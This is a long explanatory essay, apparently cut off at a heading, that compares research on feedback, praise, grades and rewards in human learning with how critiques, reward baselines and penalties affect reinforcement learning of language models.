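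Psychologists distinguish performance, what people can do during practice, from learning, the change that lasts. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, measure learning by retention (how well people do the same task later) and transfer (how well they do in a new task or setting). They review evidence that either performance or learning can change without the other.

A classic example of hidden learning is a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, who put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always found food. The third group had learned the maze without a reward and used what they knew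 once there was a reason to. Group-relative training has no such hidden learning, because the weights don't change when every attempt in a group gets zero reward.

Teachers have more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which people do well in practice but remember little afterwards. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people learned names and took three practice tests on each one. When the three tests came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items between tests, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% later. Gradually widening gaps gave the best final result, 48%. A trainer who chose among these schedules by practice scores would have picked the one with the worst retention.

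### Immediate or delayed feedback

Meta-analyses disagree about whether feedback should be immediate. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* found that delay reduced the benefit. Immediate feedback appeared to suit simple learning and delayed feedback more demanding learning, but this interaction was not statistically significant. In Cai and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis, delayed feedback had a larger average effect (0.56) than immediate feedback (0.41). However, only 7 studies used delayed feedback, compared with 38 for immediate feedback, and Clearing House Unterricht does not list timing among the significant moderators.

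An older meta-analysis of 53 studies by Kulik and Kulik (1988) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Studies of real classroom quizzes usually favored immediate feedback, while experiments in which people had to learn the content of the test itself usually favored delayed feedback. In those experiments, delayed feedback often meant seeing the same questions and answers again after a gap. Spaced repetition helps memory, so the benefit may come from the second look rather than from waiting to find out whether an answer was right. A pupil who gets a classroom quiz back late has usually moved on to another topic and may not look at it at all.

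Studies also use "delayed" to mean very different things. In *Timing's not everything* (2024), a study in medical education, delayed feedback came after a block of multiple-choice questions instead of after each one, and the difference had no discernible effect. That result is weak evidence about returning an essay after three weeks. A teacher can't work out how long is too long from an average over such different delays.

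### The guidance hypothesis

Most research on how often learners should get feedback has used movement tasks. A 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter introduced the guidance hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, frequent feedback guides people to the right movement during practice, but they come to rely on it and do worse when it stops.

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, explain that nearly all earlier experiments measured performance only during practice. A few included a later test without feedback, and in some of these the people who had received less feedback did better. But two of the studies had a serious flaw because everyone got feedback ten times, so people who got it on 10% of their attempts practiced 100 times, while those who got it on every attempt practiced only ten.

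The US Army funded Schmidt and Shapiro's work because soldiers get precise feedback on their shots in training, but smoke may prevent them from seeing whether they have hit anything in battle.

In their best-known experiment, 72 students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 1,000 milliseconds. Each student practiced 140 times. Depending on their group, students saw a graph of their times after every attempt or only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Each graph included every attempt since the previous one, so all the groups eventually got the same information. The students did the task again without feedback ten minutes and two days later.

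During practice, students who saw the graph after every attempt were off target by 22 milliseconds on average, compared with 52 for those who saw it after every 15. Ten minutes later the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed, with average errors of about 51 milliseconds for feedback after every attempt and 26 for feedback after every 15. (One sentence in the report attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but the rest of the report makes the direction clear.)

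The two-day difference was only just statistically significant, and it appeared only in how far students were from the target time, not in how consistent their movements were. In a companion experiment with 48 students, those who got feedback on every third attempt did not do significantly better later than those who got it every time.

Schmidt and Bjork offer three possible reasons why frequent feedback might weaken retention:

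- It becomes part of the task, so taking it away changes the task.
- It keeps learners from attending to the feel of their own movements, which they need in order to notice errors by themselves.
- It makes their movements too variable during practice for a stable habit to form.

The third reason follows from simple statistics. Suppose a student already aims correctly, but her times scatter randomly around the target with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If she corrects each attempt by the full error of the previous one, she adds the last attempt's random error to the next, and the scatter grows to

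√(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 milliseconds.

If she waits for 15 results and corrects by their average, most of the random errors cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 20/√15 ≈ 5 milliseconds, so the total scatter is about 21 milliseconds. In Schmidt and Shapiro's experiment, the students who got feedback after every attempt did have the largest scatter during practice, 31 milliseconds compared with 26 for the 15-attempt group, but this difference could be due to chance.

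The first reason can't be the full explanation either. In an experiment by Winstein and Schmidt, one group got feedback on every attempt. Another got it on every attempt at first and then less and less often, so that overall it got feedback on half of its attempts. The second group did better later, even on a test where everyone got feedback on every attempt.

### Does less feedback really help?

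A pre-registered meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found much less support for the hypothesis than these experiments suggest. It identified 74 eligible articles that compared feedback on every attempt with less frequent feedback, but most lacked the necessary data, so it could calculate effects for only 37 studies, with 1,145 participants. Less frequent feedback had an advantage of 0.06 soon after practice and 0.21 on later tests.

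Those two numbers differ, as the guidance hypothesis predicts, but the p-value is 0.47. If the time of the test made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance in almost half of such analyses. The result doesn't rule out a small delayed benefit, but the evidence for this well-known training principle is weaker than its reputation suggests.

Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis. They found the reversal from worse performance during practice to better retention only under particular conditions, including certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. They concluded only that learners don't need feedback after every attempt.

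Frequent feedback may even be better for harder movements. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports that people learning to coordinate the joints of the arm retained the movement better when they got feedback on every attempt rather than on half of them. The researchers suspect this was because the task was complex, since earlier studies that contradicted the hypothesis had also used complex tasks, a ski simulator and a soccer throw-in. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practiced balancing with feedback on none, a third, two thirds or all of their attempts. Only the two-thirds group improved, and no group did better than the others on a different balance task.

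Studies of writing software are closer to ordinary schoolwork. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of automated feedback, from spelling checkers to chatbots. Immediately after the intervention, the effect was 0.31 on both surface features, such as grammar and spelling, and deeper ones, such as structure and content. On later tests, the effect on surface features had disappeared (−0.02), while the effect on deeper ones was 0.54.

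Students may rely on a program for spelling because they can accept a correction without thinking, whereas they have to reorganize a weak argument themselves. The 0.54 probably doesn't mean that writing kept improving after the feedback stopped. Fewer studies usually include a later test, and the ones that did may have had better teaching. The meta-analysis also found little transfer to new writing tasks, so better essays written with the software are poor evidence that students will write a better essay on another subject without it.

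### Training with critiques that users will not provide

A model's weights don't change once developers stop training it. A saved copy will perform as well in two years as it does today, so there is no need for a delayed test of retention, although further training can overwrite what the model learned. A model also can't come to rely on rewards in the way the guidance hypothesis describes, because it never receives them as input.

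Critiques are different because the model reads them. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that gets critiques in training but not in use. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered a question, read a critique by the much larger Qwen3-235B, and tried again. Ordinary multi-turn training rewards both attempts. But the first attempt matters most, because users usually want a good answer the first time and don't write critiques.

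The table shows the percentage of problems that the learner solved after different kinds of training. The column marked "second attempt" shows results after the learner read a critique, and all the other columns show first attempts. DAPO and DeepMath are two sets of training problems.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Multi-turn | Multi-turn, second attempt | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
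|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

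Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying. After multi-turn training, the model solved 63.6% of these puzzles on the second attempt but only 35.2% on the first. That first-attempt score was slightly lower than that of a model trained with rewards and no critiques. The pattern is similar in most other rows. Multi-turn training improved first attempts over the untrained model, but rewards alone usually improved them as much. The clear exception is Binary Matrix, where the model must find each grid cell's distance to the nearest zero.

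The policy's formula explains why the critiques helped so little on first attempts. The model draws its first answer from π(y₀ | x), where x is the question, and its second from π(y₁ | x, y₀, c), where c is the critique. Rewarding the second answer makes it more probable when the input contains a critique. Because both answers come from the same weights, some of the improvement can carry over to first answers, as it seems to have done on Binary Matrix, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

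This closely matches Schmidt and Bjork's first reason, that feedback becomes part of the task. Their other two reasons don't apply, since the model has no sensations for a critique to distract it from and doesn't try to correct every random error. The consequences are also milder than the guidance hypothesis predicts. The critiques mostly failed to improve first attempts, but on most tests first attempts were not clearly worse with critiques than with rewards alone.

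### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues propose two ways to improve first attempts. Their Self Distillation method trains the model to give its improved answer without needing the critique:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The larger model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The model reads each critique and writes a second answer.
4. The training program rewards the second answers and subtracts the average reward of the *first* answers.
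5. It changes the weights so that good second answers become more probable, and bad ones less probable, in response to the question alone.

SDPO, the similarly named method from Hübotter and colleagues, only recalculates the probabilities of the original answer. Here, by contrast, the model writes a new answer, and a reward determines whether training reinforces it. A persuasive but mistaken critique therefore does less damage, as long as the reward is reliable.

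The choice of average in step 4 matters a great deal. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and the critiques help the model get all eight second answers right. If the program subtracted the second answers' own average, which is 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the first answers' average of 0.25 gives each second answer an advantage of +0.75. This problem would be common, because if 95% of second answers are right, all eight are right in about 66% of groups. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the first answers' average worked clearly better.

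Self Distillation is not an exact policy gradient for first attempts, because the second answers come from a model that has read a critique. To correct for this, the program would multiply each answer's contribution by

w = π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

which compares how probable the answer is without and with the critique. The corrected gradient would be right on average but useless in practice. On AIME 2024, the two probabilities differed by a modest factor of about 1.14 per token, but the factors multiply over a whole answer, and the average difference came to a factor of about 10⁶². A few answers would completely dominate the update. Song and colleagues therefore leave out the correction and accept some bias. Even limited versions of the correction made training unstable.

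The method raised first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves puzzles to 80.2%, but mathematics improved far less. On MATH-500, the model trained on DAPO solved 72.5% of problems with a critique and 54.8% without one, so most of the benefit still disappeared when the feedback was removed. Song and colleagues found larger gains where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, as they did for the puzzles. Research on writing software shows a similar limit on transfer.

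### Learning to predict the critique

The other method, Feedback Modeling, adds an exercise to multi-turn training. The model reads a question and its own answer and learns to predict what the critic will write. The training program minimizes

ℓ = −log π(c | x, y)

which is small when the model gives the actual critique a high probability. It combines this with the usual rewards, and the weights of the model change to improve both.

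Predicting critiques doesn't directly teach the model to write better answers, so the benefit is less obvious than with Self Distillation. But every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict, so the model, like Tolman and Honzik's rats, can learn something from attempts that earn no reward. Song and colleagues also show that, in a simplified version of early training, predicting critiques can change parts of the model's internal representations that rare rewards barely affect.

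Feedback Modeling had the best first attempts on all three puzzles and on MATH-500. When another language model graded story writing out of ten, Self Distillation scored 8.8, Feedback Modeling 8.4, rewards alone 6.8 and multi-turn training 6.4.

A model that can predict critiques can also critique its own answers when nobody else does. Song and colleagues let the trained model criticize and revise its answers for up to five rounds. Its scores rose more than those of models that weren't trained to predict critiques, although the improvement leveled off after a few rounds.

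Schmidt and Shapiro similarly suspected that students who wait for feedback learn to judge their own errors, and so stay accurate after the feedback stops. In a 1978 experiment by Hogan and Yanowitz, people who guessed their error before hearing it stayed accurate without feedback, while others got worse. But the guessers kept guessing during the final test, so guessing may have helped only at that moment. When Schmidt and Shapiro separated the effects of guessing during practice and during the test, with 64 students, guessing made no significant difference ten minutes after practice. There is therefore better evidence that practice in judging one's own work helps this model than that it helps people doing these movements.

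Some of the gains may simply come from using a much stronger model as the critic. In one example, the learner solved a problem correctly until it had to add 54,872 and 1,969, and the critique gave it the sum, 56,841, which was the final answer. Training on the second attempt then partly means copying from the critic. The content of the critiques did matter, since Self Distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. But they did not compare their results with training the learner directly on the larger model's solutions. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a critic, and Song and colleagues expect feedback from real users to be noisier and need filtering.

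### How delay and frequency affect a weight update

A student who waits three weeks for a mark may have forgotten how she solved the problem and may no longer care. A model is trained on a stored transcript, which stays the same however long the reward takes. If the model's weights have not changed in the meantime, a reward that arrives after a week produces the same update as one that arrives after a second.

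Delay does matter if training continues between the answer and its reward. The answer then comes from an older version of the model, and the current version may be much more or less likely to write it. If the current model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 1.01 times the probability that the old one did, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole answer (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). This problem has nothing to do with memory or attention, and is the same one Song and colleagues had with second attempts.

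The more common problem is credit assignment, which gets harder as the number of steps before the reward grows, however quickly those steps happen. Suppose the steps of a task contribute equally and independently to the variation in its result. Each step accounts for a tenth of the variation in a 10-step task and a three-hundredth in a 300-step task. Training then takes about 30 times as many attempts to determine whether a given step helped. Scoring individual steps can reduce that number, but delivering the same final reward sooner doesn't.

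Giving a model rewards less often has no benefit in itself. A person can learn from an attempt without feedback by noticing how it felt, but in ordinary policy gradient training an attempt without a reward contributes nothing. Occasional feedback might help people by averaging out random errors, but training already does this. For example, Song and colleagues' program collected eight answers to each of 32 questions before each update, so it based every update on 256 first attempts and their revisions.

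Findings about the best feedback schedule for students therefore don't apply directly to weight updates. But like students, a model should be tested without its feedback whenever it has read something in training that it won't have in use. In Song and colleagues' multi-turn training, accuracy on Shortest Path was 84% on the second attempt and 38% on the first, so a developer who looked only at second attempts would have overestimated how often a user who asked once would get a correct answer.

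## Praise, criticism and ranking against others

A teacher who writes "Well done!" under an essay tells the pupil that she likes it, but not what was good about it. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review suggests that such remarks do little for performance. Feedback with praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise. If scores follow a bell curve, 54% of learners who received feedback with praise would score above the control group's average, compared with 63% of those who received feedback without it.

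This fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self, but the studies with praise may have given people less information about the task. An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying only the praise.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, changed a single sentence. Many adults think that children need to hear they are clever. In a survey that Mueller and Dweck cite, 85% of parents thought they had to praise a child's ability to make the child feel smart. The first of their six experiments had 128 fifth-graders and went as follows:

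1. Each child spent four minutes on ten puzzles from a standard reasoning test.
2. The experimenter told every child that at least 80% of his or her answers were right, whatever the real score. Some children then heard "You must be smart at these problems," and others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems." A control group heard neither sentence.
3. The child chose what kind of problem to do later. Three of the four options would make the child look good, for example because the problems were easy. The fourth was problems to learn a lot from, "even if I won't look so smart."
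4. The child tried ten much harder puzzles, and the experimenter said that the result was "a lot worse."
5. The child did ten more puzzles, which were about as difficult as the first ten.

| | Praise for intelligence | Praise for effort | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems that would make them look good | 67% | 8% | about 50% |
| Wish to take the puzzles home after the failure (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
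| Enjoyment after the failure (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in puzzles solved, first set to last | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

The gap between children praised for intelligence and children praised for effort was 2.13 puzzles. About half of it came from the intelligence-praise group doing worse than the control group, and half from the effort-praise group doing better.

According to Mueller and Dweck, a child who is told that her success proves she is smart will conclude from her next failure that she is not, while a child who is told that she succeeded through work can conclude that she should work harder. When the children explained their failure, those praised for effort did put more of the blame on too little effort.

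A second experiment, with 51 children, supports this account. The experimenter asked about enjoyment and persistence right after the praise, before any failure, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also had similar expectations for their next performance, so unmet expectations probably don't explain the later drop. Earlier researchers had sometimes found ability praise more helpful than effort praise, but they had mostly studied children who kept succeeding.

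The size of the effect is a reason for caution. One sentence produced a gap of 2.13 puzzles, which is about 1.3 standard deviations and roughly three times the average benefit of feedback in Kluger and DeNisi's review.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, tested 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13 in three studies. The first study followed the original procedure closely. Children who had heard effort praise did slightly better after the failure, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The praise had no significant effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and how children explained their failure. If praise had no effect, 37% of studies with nine independent measures would still find at least one p-value below 0.05. However, performance was the measure that mattered most to the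 researchers.

In the other two studies, praise had no significant effect on performance. A third group in these studies heard that people can't change their basic ability but get hard things done by working at them. This message encourages effort without suggesting that intelligence can grow, while effort praise may do both.

An earlier version of the paper, Li and Bates's *Does mindset affect children’s ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, reports that the first study had 190 children from one school in Harbin and no control group. Each study had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so each would almost certainly have detected an effect of 1.3. But the children in Harbin found the first puzzles very easy. At least half got every one right, while the American children had solved 5.2 out of 10 on average. Praise may affect children differently when they have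 really succeeded, and the two groups also grew up in different school cultures.

*Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, by Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 150 American children aged 7 and 8, who moved shapes into place to complete pictures on a screen. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance. After a failure, persistence and self-ratings did not differ between children who had heard "You must be good at puzzles" and children who had heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle."

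With 30 children per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. In a secondary comparison, children praised for effort did better than children given no praise, by 0.61 standard deviations. This fits part of the original result, but it doesn't support the idea that praising ability is especially harmful.

Other results are more favorable to the original claim. *Perseverance in motor tasks* (De Meester, Galle and colleagues, 2024) compared praise for talent with praise for perseverance in physical tasks. *Not all praise is equal*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, describes a matching experiment in which children praised for effort and strategy practiced longer after a failure than children who were praised for themselves or received no feedback.

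Age and sincerity may explain some of the disagreement. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues mention evidence that effort praise can backfire with adolescents, who may take it to mean that the adult doubts their ability. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, a 2002 review, concludes that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Praise helps most when the child believes it is sincere and when it refers to causes the child can control, doesn't rely too much on comparison with others, and sets standards the child can reach. Meyer and colleagues add that praise can reduce engagement if it implies that the pupil has already reached the goal.

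Praising effort still seems the safer choice for children, but one sentence probably makes far less difference than the 1998 experiment suggested.

### Grades and comments

Grades often show how a pupil compares with the rest of the class. Some people advise teachers to give comments without grades. Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, notes that they typically cite a single experiment from 1988.

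The experiment in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) involved twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israel. The pupils made words from a set of letters and did a test of creative thinking. Two days later, they got their work back with feedback and did new tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback. Three hours later, they got the second feedback and did a last set of tasks, which they knew nobody would evaluate.

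Four classes got comments that each praised one thing and suggested one improvement, such as "maybe it is possible to think of more long words." Four got grades from 40 to 99, which Butler had fitted to a bell curve, and the other four got both. She analyzed the results of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The table shows average scores on the word task.

| Feedback | High achievers, first session | High achievers, last session | Low achievers, first session | Low achievers, last session |
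|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grades | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Both | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Pupils who received both a grade and a comment scored lower on the word task than pupils who received only a grade, and about the same on the creative task.

The pupils seem to have paid little attention to a comment when it came with a grade. Of those who got only comments, 84% could later recall the whole comment, while only 45% of those who got both remembered any part of it. Among pupils who had read in their comment that they could think of more long words, 92% of the comments-only group then wrote more of them, compared with 35% of those who also got a grade. All the pupils had heard at the start that long words counted for more, so extra information can't explain the difference.

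Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback, but her statistics treat the pupils as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment also lasted only three days, and some of the harm appeared only after grading stopped. While high achievers still expected grades, they scored 25.0 on the word task, almost the same as the 25.4 scored by those who expected comments. The graded pupils' low scores in the last session may mean only that they saw no reason to try.

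Other researchers have had better results with grades and comments together. In a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, described in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, students who got a grade with a standard comment later scored higher than those who got only a grade. Students with individual comments did better still.

Alison Koenka, an educational psychologist, and colleagues later combined the research on school pupils in four meta-analyses. Grades improved achievement but lowered motivation compared with no feedback. They led to poorer achievement and less favorable motivation than comments did. In another study by Koenka, described by Ohio State University, students who got grades with written comments on a high-stakes test were more motivated than students who got no feedback.

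The evidence therefore supports comments more than grades, but Butler's finding that adding a grade cancels out the benefit of a comment is much less certain. It may apply mainly when the grade ranks pupils against one another.

### Adding points to every reward

A teacher who praises everyone may lift the mood of a class or make her praise worthless. If a grader adds the same number of points to every reward in reinforcement learning, the expected update to the model doesn't change. The proof takes two lines, where R is the reward and b is the bonus:

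E[(R + b) ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[R ∇ log π(y | x)] + b · E[∇ log π(y | x)]

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers y. Their probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the term with b disappears. The bonus can differ between questions, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer. A grader who is generous in history and strict in mathematics still has the same expected effect on the answers to each question.

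A bonus can make training much noisier, however. In the toy policy from the first section, with a 25% chance of a right answer, the gradient estimate from one attempt has a mean of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the grader adds 10 points to every reward, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 4.7. The program would then need about 200 times as many attempts to get an equally precise estimate. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the bonus and the noise it adds.

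Generosity does matter when the scale has a maximum. Suppose four answers deserve 7, 8, 9 and 10 points out of 10, and a generous grader adds 2 points to each, up to the limit, so the rewards become 9, 10, 10 and 10. The best answer's advantage falls from +1.5 to +0.25, the same as the second-worst answer's. The model can no longer learn which of the top three is best, because the limit has removed the differences between their scores. Without the limit, the extra 2 points would not have changed any answer's advantage.

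### Grading on a curve

Group-relative training also grades on a curve. An answer that scores 6 out of 10 has an advantage of +2 if its group averages 4, and −2 if its group averages 8.

Grading pupils against each other can do harm. In Butler's second session, low achievers who expected comments rated their interest in the tasks at 6.2 out of 7, while those who expected grades rated it at 3.5. High achievers who expected grades rated it at 5.6. A pupil near the bottom of the class can improve and still get a low grade if the others improve too.

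A model's attempts all come from the same model, so grading them on a curve compares the model with itself rather than with rivals, and no attempt is aware that it ranked last.

Subtracting the policy's true average reward leaves the expected update unchanged, as proved above. In practice, the program subtracts the group's average reward, which includes the reward for the answer being scored. With eight attempts, this makes the expected update one eighth smaller but doesn't change its direction. In the toy policy, subtracting the true average of 0.25 reduces the standard deviation of a single attempt's estimate from 0.32 to 0.22.

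It is common to also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this is riskier. If seven answers get the same score and the eighth gets a higher one, the eighth has an advantage of about +2.65 whether it leads by five points or by a tenth of a point. So when a reward model's scores are off by a few tenths, a meaningless lead can change the weights as much as a real one. Grading on a curve causes a similar problem in a class of nearly equal pupils, because the teacher has to turn tiny differences into different grades.

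### Learning from right answers or wrong ones

Negative feedback seems to do people less harm than is often assumed. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies with children and adults, found that negative feedback lowered people's interest and sense of competence compared with positive feedback. The effect was much smaller when negative feedback was compared with neutral feedback or none. Much of the difference between negative and positive feedback may therefore come from the benefit of positive feedback.

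Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding experiment on models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, training them only on right answers or only on wrong ones. In one condition, right answers to mathematics problems earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers had no effect. In the other, wrong answers earned −1 and right answers had no effect.

Training only on right answers made the model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. But when it had many attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training, because its answers had become too similar. Training only on wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, improved results for any number of attempts up to 256 and often matched or beat standard methods that use both.

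The two schemes have the same expected gradient, because rewards of 1 and 0 are rewards of 0 and −1 with 1 added to each, and adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference on average. The schemes differ when the program samples only a few of the possible answers.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. A and B are both right and each have a probability of 40%. C is wrong and has a probability of 20%. If the model gives answer A and the program rewards it with a step of size 1, the probabilities change to 63% for A, 23% for B and 14% for C. B becomes less likely even though it is just as good as A. If the model instead gives answer C and the program penalizes it, A and B both rise to about 46% and C falls to 7%.

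Averaged over the answers the model might give, the two schemes push equally hard toward A and B. But in practice, training makes many updates from small samples, and each reward for A makes A more likely to recur. If all eight attempts are right, training on right answers still favors whichever ones the model happened to give, while training on wrong answers stops. This would explain why training on right answers reduces the variety of a model's answers.

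Zhu and colleagues found that combining rewards and penalties worked well when they kept the penalties at full weight and cut the weight of the rewards to a tenth. Their experiments included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores Shao and colleagues raised with random rewards, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the information in the penalties. The results also come from mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

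None of this supports harsh criticism of pupils. Penalizing a wrong answer helps a model because it leaves several right answers available, which has nothing to do with a pupil's sense of competence.

### Praise, threats and tips in prompts

A prompt, the text that a user gives a model, can include praise or a threat. Many users believed that offering a tip would improve a model's answers, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better if you threaten them.

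In *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You, but Will You Care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added offers of money or threats to difficult multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science questions, and asked several models each question repeatedly. Neither had a consistent effect on overall scores. They sometimes made a large difference to a single question, but it was hard to predict whether they would help or hurt. A user who tries a threat once and gets a better answer can therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that threats work in general.

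Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. The model got 80.8% right when the questions were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude. This is weak evidence that rudeness improves accuracy, because four points is only two questions out of 50, and making a question rude also changes its wording in other ways.

Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced. They also tested the effect of what a user says before the model answers, so they don't show how a model responds to praise or criticism of an answer it has already given. Mueller and Dweck's effect appeared only after a child had succeeded, heard praise and then failed. A comparable test would repeat that sequence with a model within one conversation.

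### Caregivers' praise as a reward

Parents rarely correct a small child's grammar, but they respond in other ways that could help the child learn it. Researchers can't ethically give some children only praise and others only questions for years, so Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used small language models instead. They first trained the models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children. Then they turned four kinds of caregiver feedback into rewards:

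- Structural alignment means that the adult reuses the form of the child's sentence. For example, a child says "I eat" and the adult answers "Mommy eats too."
- Communicative feedback shows whether the adult understood, as with "okay" or "what?"
- Semantic contingency means that the adult stays close to what the child was talking about.
- Affective feedback is warmth or approval, such as "that's amazing!"

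For each kind, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on recorded conversations to predict the adult's response from the child's words alone. The small language model then produced sentences, and the training program rewarded those that would probably have earned, for example, a warm response. The table shows how each reward changed the estimated share of grammatical sentences, compared with models trained only on adults' speech.

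| Reward | After 1 million words (percentage points) | After 10 million words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The 2.4 for communicative feedback was not statistically significant at the usual level. Requests for clarification, such as "what?", produced most of the benefit of communicative feedback. Acknowledgments such as "okay" made no significant difference.

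A constant bonus has no expected effect, so these models can learn from a parent's warmth as a reward only if it varies from sentence to sentence. They then learn whatever the warmth correlates with, and in these recordings it did not correlate with correct grammar. The affective reward made the models' sentences longer, which creates more chances for mistakes, but grammar was worse even after Liu and colleagues accounted for length.

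Structural alignment probably worked because adults are more likely to reuse a child's phrase when it is well formed. Semantic contingency may have failed because adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence with the mistake corrected. That reply stays very close to the child's meaning, so the faulty sentence earns a high reward. A child can learn from hearing the corrected sentence, but the reward model reduces it to a number.

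None of the four rewards reliably helped the models on standard tests, which check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical wrong one. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did help, so the models could learn more grammar than they did from the caregivers' feedback. The experiments used one small type of model and only the words of each conversation, without tone of voice, gestures or facial expressions.

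The models learned grammar better from an adult who reused the form of a sentence than from one who said it was amazing. This doesn't show that praise is useless to children, who may talk more when adults respond warmly. How children interpret praise has no counterpart in a weight update, where approval matters only through the differences in reward it creates.

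## Rewards and the learner's own motives

A child who likes drawing may draw less after an adult rewards her for it. Psychologists call this the undermining effect. It worries teachers because they want pupils to keep reading after the gold stars stop.

### A certificate for drawing

The best-known experiment is by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They put out felt-tip pens during free play at a nursery school, watched who used them, and chose 51 of the keenest children. The experiment then went as follows:

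1. Each child went to a separate room and drew for an adult for about six minutes.
2. One group heard beforehand that they would get a "Good Player Award", a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise. A third group neither expected nor received anything.
3. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how long each child chose to draw.

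Children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for children who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise. Judges also rated the pictures drawn for the promised certificate lower, at 2.2 out of 5, against 2.7 with no certificate and 2.9 with a surprise one.

Because the surprise certificate did no harm, the damage must come from the promise, not the reward itself. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) lists four more studies that found the same pattern in preschool and elementary school children, with other tasks and rewards. But as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out, nearly all research on the effect uses simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, which are very different from a year of algebra.

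### The dispute over how general it is

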